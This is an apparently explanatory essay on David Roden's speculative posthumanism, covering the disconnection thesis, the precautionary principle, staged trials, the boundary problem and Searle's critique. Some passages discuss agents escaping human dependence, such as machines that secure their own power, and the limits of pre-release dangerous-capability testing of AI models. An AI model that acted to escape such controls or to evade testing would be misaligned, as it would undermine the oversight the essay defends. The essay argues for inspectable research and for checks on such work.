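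It is also unclear whose autonomy the advice protects. Roden told Konior that the position presupposes something like a stable, embodied agent, or a population of them, but radical flexibility might put an end to that agent. If a person changes so much that little of her remains, it is odd to say she has preserved her autonomy. One agent's gain in autonomy may also reduce another's. For example, a company that replaces its staff with machines may become better able to survive a changing market but leave the people it dismisses less able to do so.

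Roden conceded in the interview that maximising one's options might create a feedback loop, in which greater functional autonomy makes still greater autonomy necessary. If every agent responds to an unpredictable world by experimenting on itself, the world becomes less predictable for all of them. An agreement to slow down might then protect everyone's autonomy better than more experiments would, even though each agent acting alone still has a reason to experiment.

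### Recognising a disconnection

In the 2018 article Roden raised a difficulty that affects both arguments. In *Posthuman Life* a minimal agent is a system that maintains itself, but it is hard to say in general what counts as self-maintenance. Animals preserve a bodily boundary, and many keep a steady temperature, but a hyperplastic agent, able to rewrite any part of itself, might have no boundary or temperature to preserve. If such agents are possible, there may be agents that nobody could recognise as agents.

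Roden presents the resulting puzzle as a conversation between two sea monsters. Scylla holds that the concept of an agent extends to things we can't recognise as agents. Charybdis finds this absurd, since a concept can hardly cover cases nobody could apply it to. Siding with Charybdis would save the old definition, but Roden thinks it would leave us saying only that agents are whatever we call agents, which doesn't help us work out what might exist after us. He therefore accepts that the concept is indeterminate. Since only agents can disconnect, we can no longer use the disconnection thesis to tell when a disconnection has happened. The boundary of the Wide Human also becomes doubtful.

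This is awkward for Roden, who has promised that evaluation will become possible during or after the event. People who can't tell whether the event has happened don't know when to begin evaluating, or when to call off a trial. Yet Roden still held in 2018 that posthuman prospects can be identified or evaluated only by bringing them about. He seems to think that the means of judging posthumans, if there are any, will appear when posthumans do. The people who took part may not be able to use those means.

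The argument for taking part is weakest in the strangest cases, where people might not recognise that a disconnection has happened. Observers could easily see that robots running their own mines and workshops on an asteroid had become independent. Roden could restrict the argument to disconnections that people can recognise, but it would then not apply to the most alien lives, which were the ones that made the impasse seem hopeless.

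His later work took another direction. *Subtractive-Catastrophic Xenophilia* (2019) opens with the French philosopher Alain Badiou and a method called subtraction, which uses the inaccessibility of an unknowable reality as a way to approach it. By 2020 he was telling Konior that ethics "is made rather than recognized" and that it is "wrong-headed" to look to posthumanism for ethical guidance. His posthumanism even allows a gentle path to human extinction to be considered as an ethical option, without recommending one. He still believes that nobody can know the posthuman without making it. He had earlier combined that belief with the duty to account to argue for taking part, but the duty plays no role in what he told Konior.

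Art is again as important to Roden as it was in 2010. He told Konior that stories such as J. G. Ballard's *Crash* represent possible bodies and are also ways of intervening in the bodies we have. He also wondered in the interview what might follow from the pleasurable thought of being food for a lover or an alien god, and whether it could generate a politics, though he laughed and said he wasn't proposing it as a lifestyle. He has since published *Snuff Memories* (2021) and *Xenoerotics* (2023).

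## Precaution, prohibition and who decides

People unconvinced by the argument for taking part might want governments to ban the technologies that could lead to posthumans. Roden thinks nobody could draw up a good list of those technologies, partly because of the theory of technology he sets out in *Posthuman Life*.

### A system that nobody steers

In *The Technological Society*, the French thinker Jacques Ellul rejected the common view that technologies are neutral tools and that we can judge only the ends people use them for. By "technique" he meant any method that people adopt because it is efficient, from a machine tool to a way of running an office. He argued that techniques had combined into a system that grows by itself and crowds out other values, and that people could not keep its good side while suppressing the bad.

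In *In and Out of Control*, Roden agrees that technical change may feed on itself and escape anyone's control, but he denies that it imposes any particular set of values. People can copy a technique from one setting to another, where it may serve a different purpose, so he doubts that techniques share an essence such as efficiency. In *Posthuman Life*, he writes that techniques have "a multiplicative effect on the development of other techniques", including techniques in separate fields. CRISPR gene editing, for example, grew out of research on how bacteria resist viruses, and some of that research came from a company that made cultures for yogurt and cheese.

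In 2018, Roden called the resulting system "non-purposive, counter-final, not a project". Individual engineers have purposes, but he thinks the system as a whole has none.

This makes selective bans difficult. Lawmakers have to name what they are banning, and a technique that looks harmless may become dangerous only when someone combines it with another from a field lawmakers weren't watching. The reasons for a ban can also go out of date. As Nemura explains, Roden thinks systems beyond anyone's final control can change the circumstances in which people had adopted an ethical judgement. For example, a rule against editing embryos would lose much of its point if doctors could make the same changes in adults.

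But people can control parts of a system that has no overall purpose. Speed limits work even though nobody designed road traffic as a whole. In 1987 governments agreed to cut back chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and they later phased them out almost completely. They knew what to restrict because chemists had worked out in 1974 how these gases could destroy the ozone layer. So Roden's case against bans depends mainly on whether people can learn in time which technologies to control, and little on the lack of an overall purpose.

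### Strict and moderate precaution

The precautionary principle seems to fit this situation well. It has no standard wording, but every version puts a heavier burden of proof on those who propose a possibly very harmful activity than on those who oppose it. Roden raises it as an objection to his own view in the 2012 essay. Even if the grounds for expecting harm were fairly weak, anyone who wanted a disconnection would have to show that it wouldn't go very wrong. If nobody can know a disconnection's character until it happens, nobody can show this. Roden would then have replaced one impasse with another, because helping to create posthumans would be wrong even as a way of evaluating them.

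His reply depends on how strict the principle is. A very strict version would forbid any technology whose long-term effects are at all uncertain. Roden follows Allen Buchanan in arguing that this version defeats itself, because it would forbid almost every decision about technology, including the decision to give one up. People already depend on technical systems, so abandoning one could be as disastrous as keeping it. Something like this happened in Sri Lanka in 2021, when the government banned imports of chemical fertiliser. Rice harvests fell sharply, and the government reversed the ban within months.

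Under a moderate version of the precautionary principle, people would take precautions only when there is reasonable evidence of possible harm. In the posthuman case, they would "flag" activities that might produce bad disconnections, even if the evidence was far from conclusive. Roden accepts this version but thinks they would do so too late for it to be of much use, because the evidence won't exist until a technology is about to produce a disconnection.

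He supports this with an example from the history of logic. In the nineteenth century, George Boole and Gottlob Frege developed formal languages for logical reasoning. Modern programming languages build on that work, but no forecaster at the time could have predicted its enormous effects, since industry had nothing comparable. Roden sees no reason to think we are better at predicting where today's research will lead.

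The example is convincing about Frege's day, but someone could have warned people at many later points. In 1937 the American engineer Claude Shannon showed that Boole's algebra could describe electrical switching circuits, and by 1950 several working computers existed. An observer in 1950 couldn't have foreseen social media, but she could have seen that machines would take over a great deal of calculation, decades before most people owned a computer.

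Some warnings even come before the invention. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered that uranium atoms could split, and he soon tried to keep the idea secret because he saw that it might lead to bombs. Roden is right that only a working model proves a technology feasible, but his moderate principle requires only reasonable evidence, which can exist much earlier.

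Roden's definition also helps people who want to warn others that posthumans may be emerging. He defines posthumans by their independence, so we know roughly what to look for, such as a machine that can secure its own power and repairs, or a synthetic organism that can live and reproduce outside the laboratory. These signs would be less useful for detecting slow changes in human beings, like the gradual loss of language. They also wouldn't show whether a coming disconnection would be good or bad. But when the stakes are this high, knowing that one is coming would be a good enough reason to slow down and examine it.

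Roden doesn't discuss the testing of advanced AI models, but it offers a present-day check on the claim about late warnings. In 2026, leading developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before release. The tests come late in that the model already exists, but it still runs on hardware that people own and can switch off, so a warning would leave time to act. A reassuring result is less informative, because testers mostly find the dangers they thought to look for.

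### Does precaution require knowing the worst case?

Roden made a shorter argument in his 2011 abstract. He wrote that precaution is justified only where people know the worst case, and that speculative posthumanism rules out such knowledge. This makes some sense if precaution means following what decision theorists call maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Nobody can apply that rule without knowing the worst outcomes.

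But people can recognize an outcome bad enough to justify caution without knowing the worst one. The 2012 essay mentions posthuman futures that would bring the rapid extinction of all humans, "or something even worse". If extinction is a real possibility, there is already a strong reason for caution, and the chance of something worse strengthens it. Roden could answer that abstaining has an unknown worst case too, since a world that gave up advanced technology might also come to a terrible end. That is a fair reply, but at best it gives no reason to prefer either option. In 2011 Roden went on to conclude that speculative posthumanism supports radical self-alteration, but not knowing how badly something could turn out is no reason to do it.

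In 2012 Roden dropped the claim about worst cases and drew a much weaker conclusion, that trying to create or become posthumans "is compatible with a reasonably constrained" precautionary principle. Many activities are compatible with moderate precaution even though there is no reason to take them up, so any positive reason has to come from the argument for taking part.

Even the compatibility claim depends on a doubtful step. Roden says that if the potential for a bad disconnection becomes visible only late, we have to put ourselves in a position to see it. This is a reason to have good observers close to the research, with the authority to stop it when they see a warning sign, but not obviously a reason to become one of the builders.

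### Trials in stages

A cautious society might try to approach disconnection in small, reversible steps. Biologists already take a similar precaution with modified microbes. In 2015 two American teams reported bacteria that they had redesigned to need an amino acid not found in nature, so that the bacteria would die if they escaped. Researchers could give a new kind of agent a comparable dependence, study the agent, and relax the restrictions only if each stage went well.

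The last step, which frees the agent from depending on us, would still be the most informative and the hardest to undo. Some features of an agent may appear only then, such as how it treats humans once it has nothing to gain from them. Earlier steps could reveal others much sooner. If a being suffers because of how its makers built it, it may well suffer in the laboratory too, and they could find this out before deciding whether to go further. Staged trials can therefore give people good reasons to stop, but not the same assurance that it is safe to continue.

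Roden's theory of technology suggests that destroying an organism may not fully reverse a trial, because researchers can't make everyone forget how they made it. If techniques spread across fields, a method developed for a careful trial may soon turn up in a careless one. Whether a trial can be reversed therefore depends partly on what the researchers publish and who else can use it.

### Who is entitled to decide?

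Even with good evidence, somebody would have to decide whether to go ahead. In *Posthuman Life*, and again in the 2018 article, Roden argues that this can't be an ordinary matter for the state. He says a "state politics" of disconnection is impossible because nobody can settle whose voices should count without already taking a position on the question being decided.

Suppose a country holds a referendum on whether to allow a technology that might produce posthumans. If only present humans vote, the beings whose existence is at stake have no say. Giving them a say would mean creating them first, which would settle the question before the vote. The technology might also change the voters, since people who had already altered themselves might want things that nobody wanted before, and the country would have to decide whether to count them as the same electorate. Roden adds that the ideal knowledge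 for making such a decision would come only after the event.

Political theorists call the general form of this difficulty the boundary problem. A people can't vote on who belongs to the people unless someone has already settled who gets to vote. States still make such decisions. In 1918, a British House of Commons elected only by men gave the vote to many women. The procedure wasn't neutral, but hardly anyone now thinks the result was illegitimate. Posthumans are a harder case, because the women of 1918 already existed and had campaigned for decades. Still, the comparison suggests that "impossible" is too strong, and that Roden has shown only that a state can't decide neutrally. Governments also have to make all their other decisions without ideal knowledge.

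The argument also applies to private experimenters. A company that creates an independent posthuman changes who will have a say in the future, and does so without asking anyone. If a parliament isn't entitled to settle the question for everybody, it is hard to see why a laboratory would be. Roden might say that experimenters, unlike states, don't claim to decide on anyone else's behalf. This is plausible when someone alters her own body and affects only herself, but much less so when her experiment could produce something that competes with everybody else for land and energy.

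If nobody has the authority to decide, whoever acts first will settle the matter, and that will usually be someone with a lot of money. A temporary ban has the advantage of keeping the question open, since a later parliament could lift it, whereas nobody may be able to undo a disconnection. A permanent ban would be harder to defend on these grounds, because it would also settle the matter for people who haven't been born.

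Roden has given a reason to think that experimenters must answer to other people. In *Politics as Zombie Warfare*, a post from his blog Enemy Industry that another site republished, Roden (writing as turingcop, 2015) criticises the transhumanist Steve Fuller, who had compared people content with a natural lifespan to zombies. On Roden's reading, Fuller's options for dealing with them were to kill them, avoid them or bring them fully to life. Roden replies that transhumanists inherit the humanist commitment to reason, so they must justify their political aims in terms that reasonable opponents could accept, and be ready to give those aims up if the opponents have better arguments. He says this rules out Fuller's approach even for those who choose persuasion, because they would still be treating their opponents as less than rational.

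Roden adds that for speculative posthumanists the requirement holds only "locally", among beings who can recognise one another as reasoners, so it might not apply to a swarm intelligence. But the people who would build the first posthumans and their neighbours can recognise one another in this way. It seems to follow, though Roden doesn't say so, that the builders owe their neighbours a justification before they start, whatever standards apply afterwards.

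### Searle on regulation and risk

In his review of *Posthuman Life*, Searle doubts that Roden's openness to posthumans is compatible with other things we ought to want from technology. He wants democratically agreed ethical limits on technology to become stricter, and he wants engineers to build moral principles into machines that make their own decisions. He also finds no guidance in the book on regulating existential risks, which could end both humans and posthumans. He warns that posthumans may well emerge from military or corporate competition, where the most resources go, and be terrifying for that reason.

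Searle does not favor blanket prohibition. He praises Roden for warning that banning disruptive technologies too quickly might prevent "something infinitely more brilliant" than us.

Roden does not appear to have replied to Searle on Enemy Industry, but his other texts suggest some answers. The post about Fuller is compatible with democratic limits, since a commitment to public justification is a large part of what democrats ask for, but the 2018 argument against a state politics of disconnection is hard to reconcile with them. In *Stalinism as Transhumanism*, his own essay on Fuller, Searle writes that a state has the job of modernising society but also of protecting people from modernisation, so that nobody treats them as mere parts in a machine. A government can do the protective job without being neutral between humans and posthumans, because it only has to look after the citizens it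 has and needn't claim to speak for everyone who might ever exist.

Roden's position allows governments to act against existential risks such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. These dangers are already familiar enough for his moderate principle to apply, and people who hope for a posthuman future have as much reason as anyone to want to survive until then. Searle's complaint is more serious when the disconnection itself is the danger. Roden admits that some disconnections could be very bad for humans, but he gives no method for weighing that danger against the value of finding out what posthumans would be like.

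Roden also touches on commercial origins with his example of Economics 2.0, in which software agents take over an economy. But he draws no conclusion about who should be allowed to build posthumans, though his own reasoning supports one. His case for taking part rests on the chance to evaluate posthumans. Armies and companies often keep their most important work secret, so the rest of the world might learn nothing from a posthuman that emerged from one of their projects until it was too late to respond. Anyone who accepts Roden's argument should therefore prefer research that outsiders can inspect.

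### What this means for policy

Roden rules out few policies. He rejects a ban on everything whose long-term effects are uncertain and any politics that treats opponents as obstacles. He doesn't say that governments may not regulate particular technologies, and the moderate principle he accepts would call for precautions wherever there was reasonable evidence of serious harm.

Roden permits much more than he recommends. In the 2015 post, turingcop denies that there is a single right attitude to extending life, and says it needn't be irrational to choose some posthuman alterations at serious risk to one's life, with space colonisation as an example. People take these risks for themselves. Imposing risks on others needs a separate justification, which Roden doesn't provide. A government could therefore accept nearly everything he says, give adults wide freedom to alter themselves, and still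 require a licence for any project that might produce agents able to survive and multiply without us.

Roden doesn't say how much evidence of harm would be enough to stop a project once someone has raised a concern, or who could legitimately stop it if the state can't be neutral. If, as he held in 2018, there is no general test for a disconnection, a law against disconnection as such would be very hard to enforce. Lawmakers would do better to regulate things that inspectors can check, such as whether a machine can build copies of itself or whether a modified organism can live outside the laboratory.
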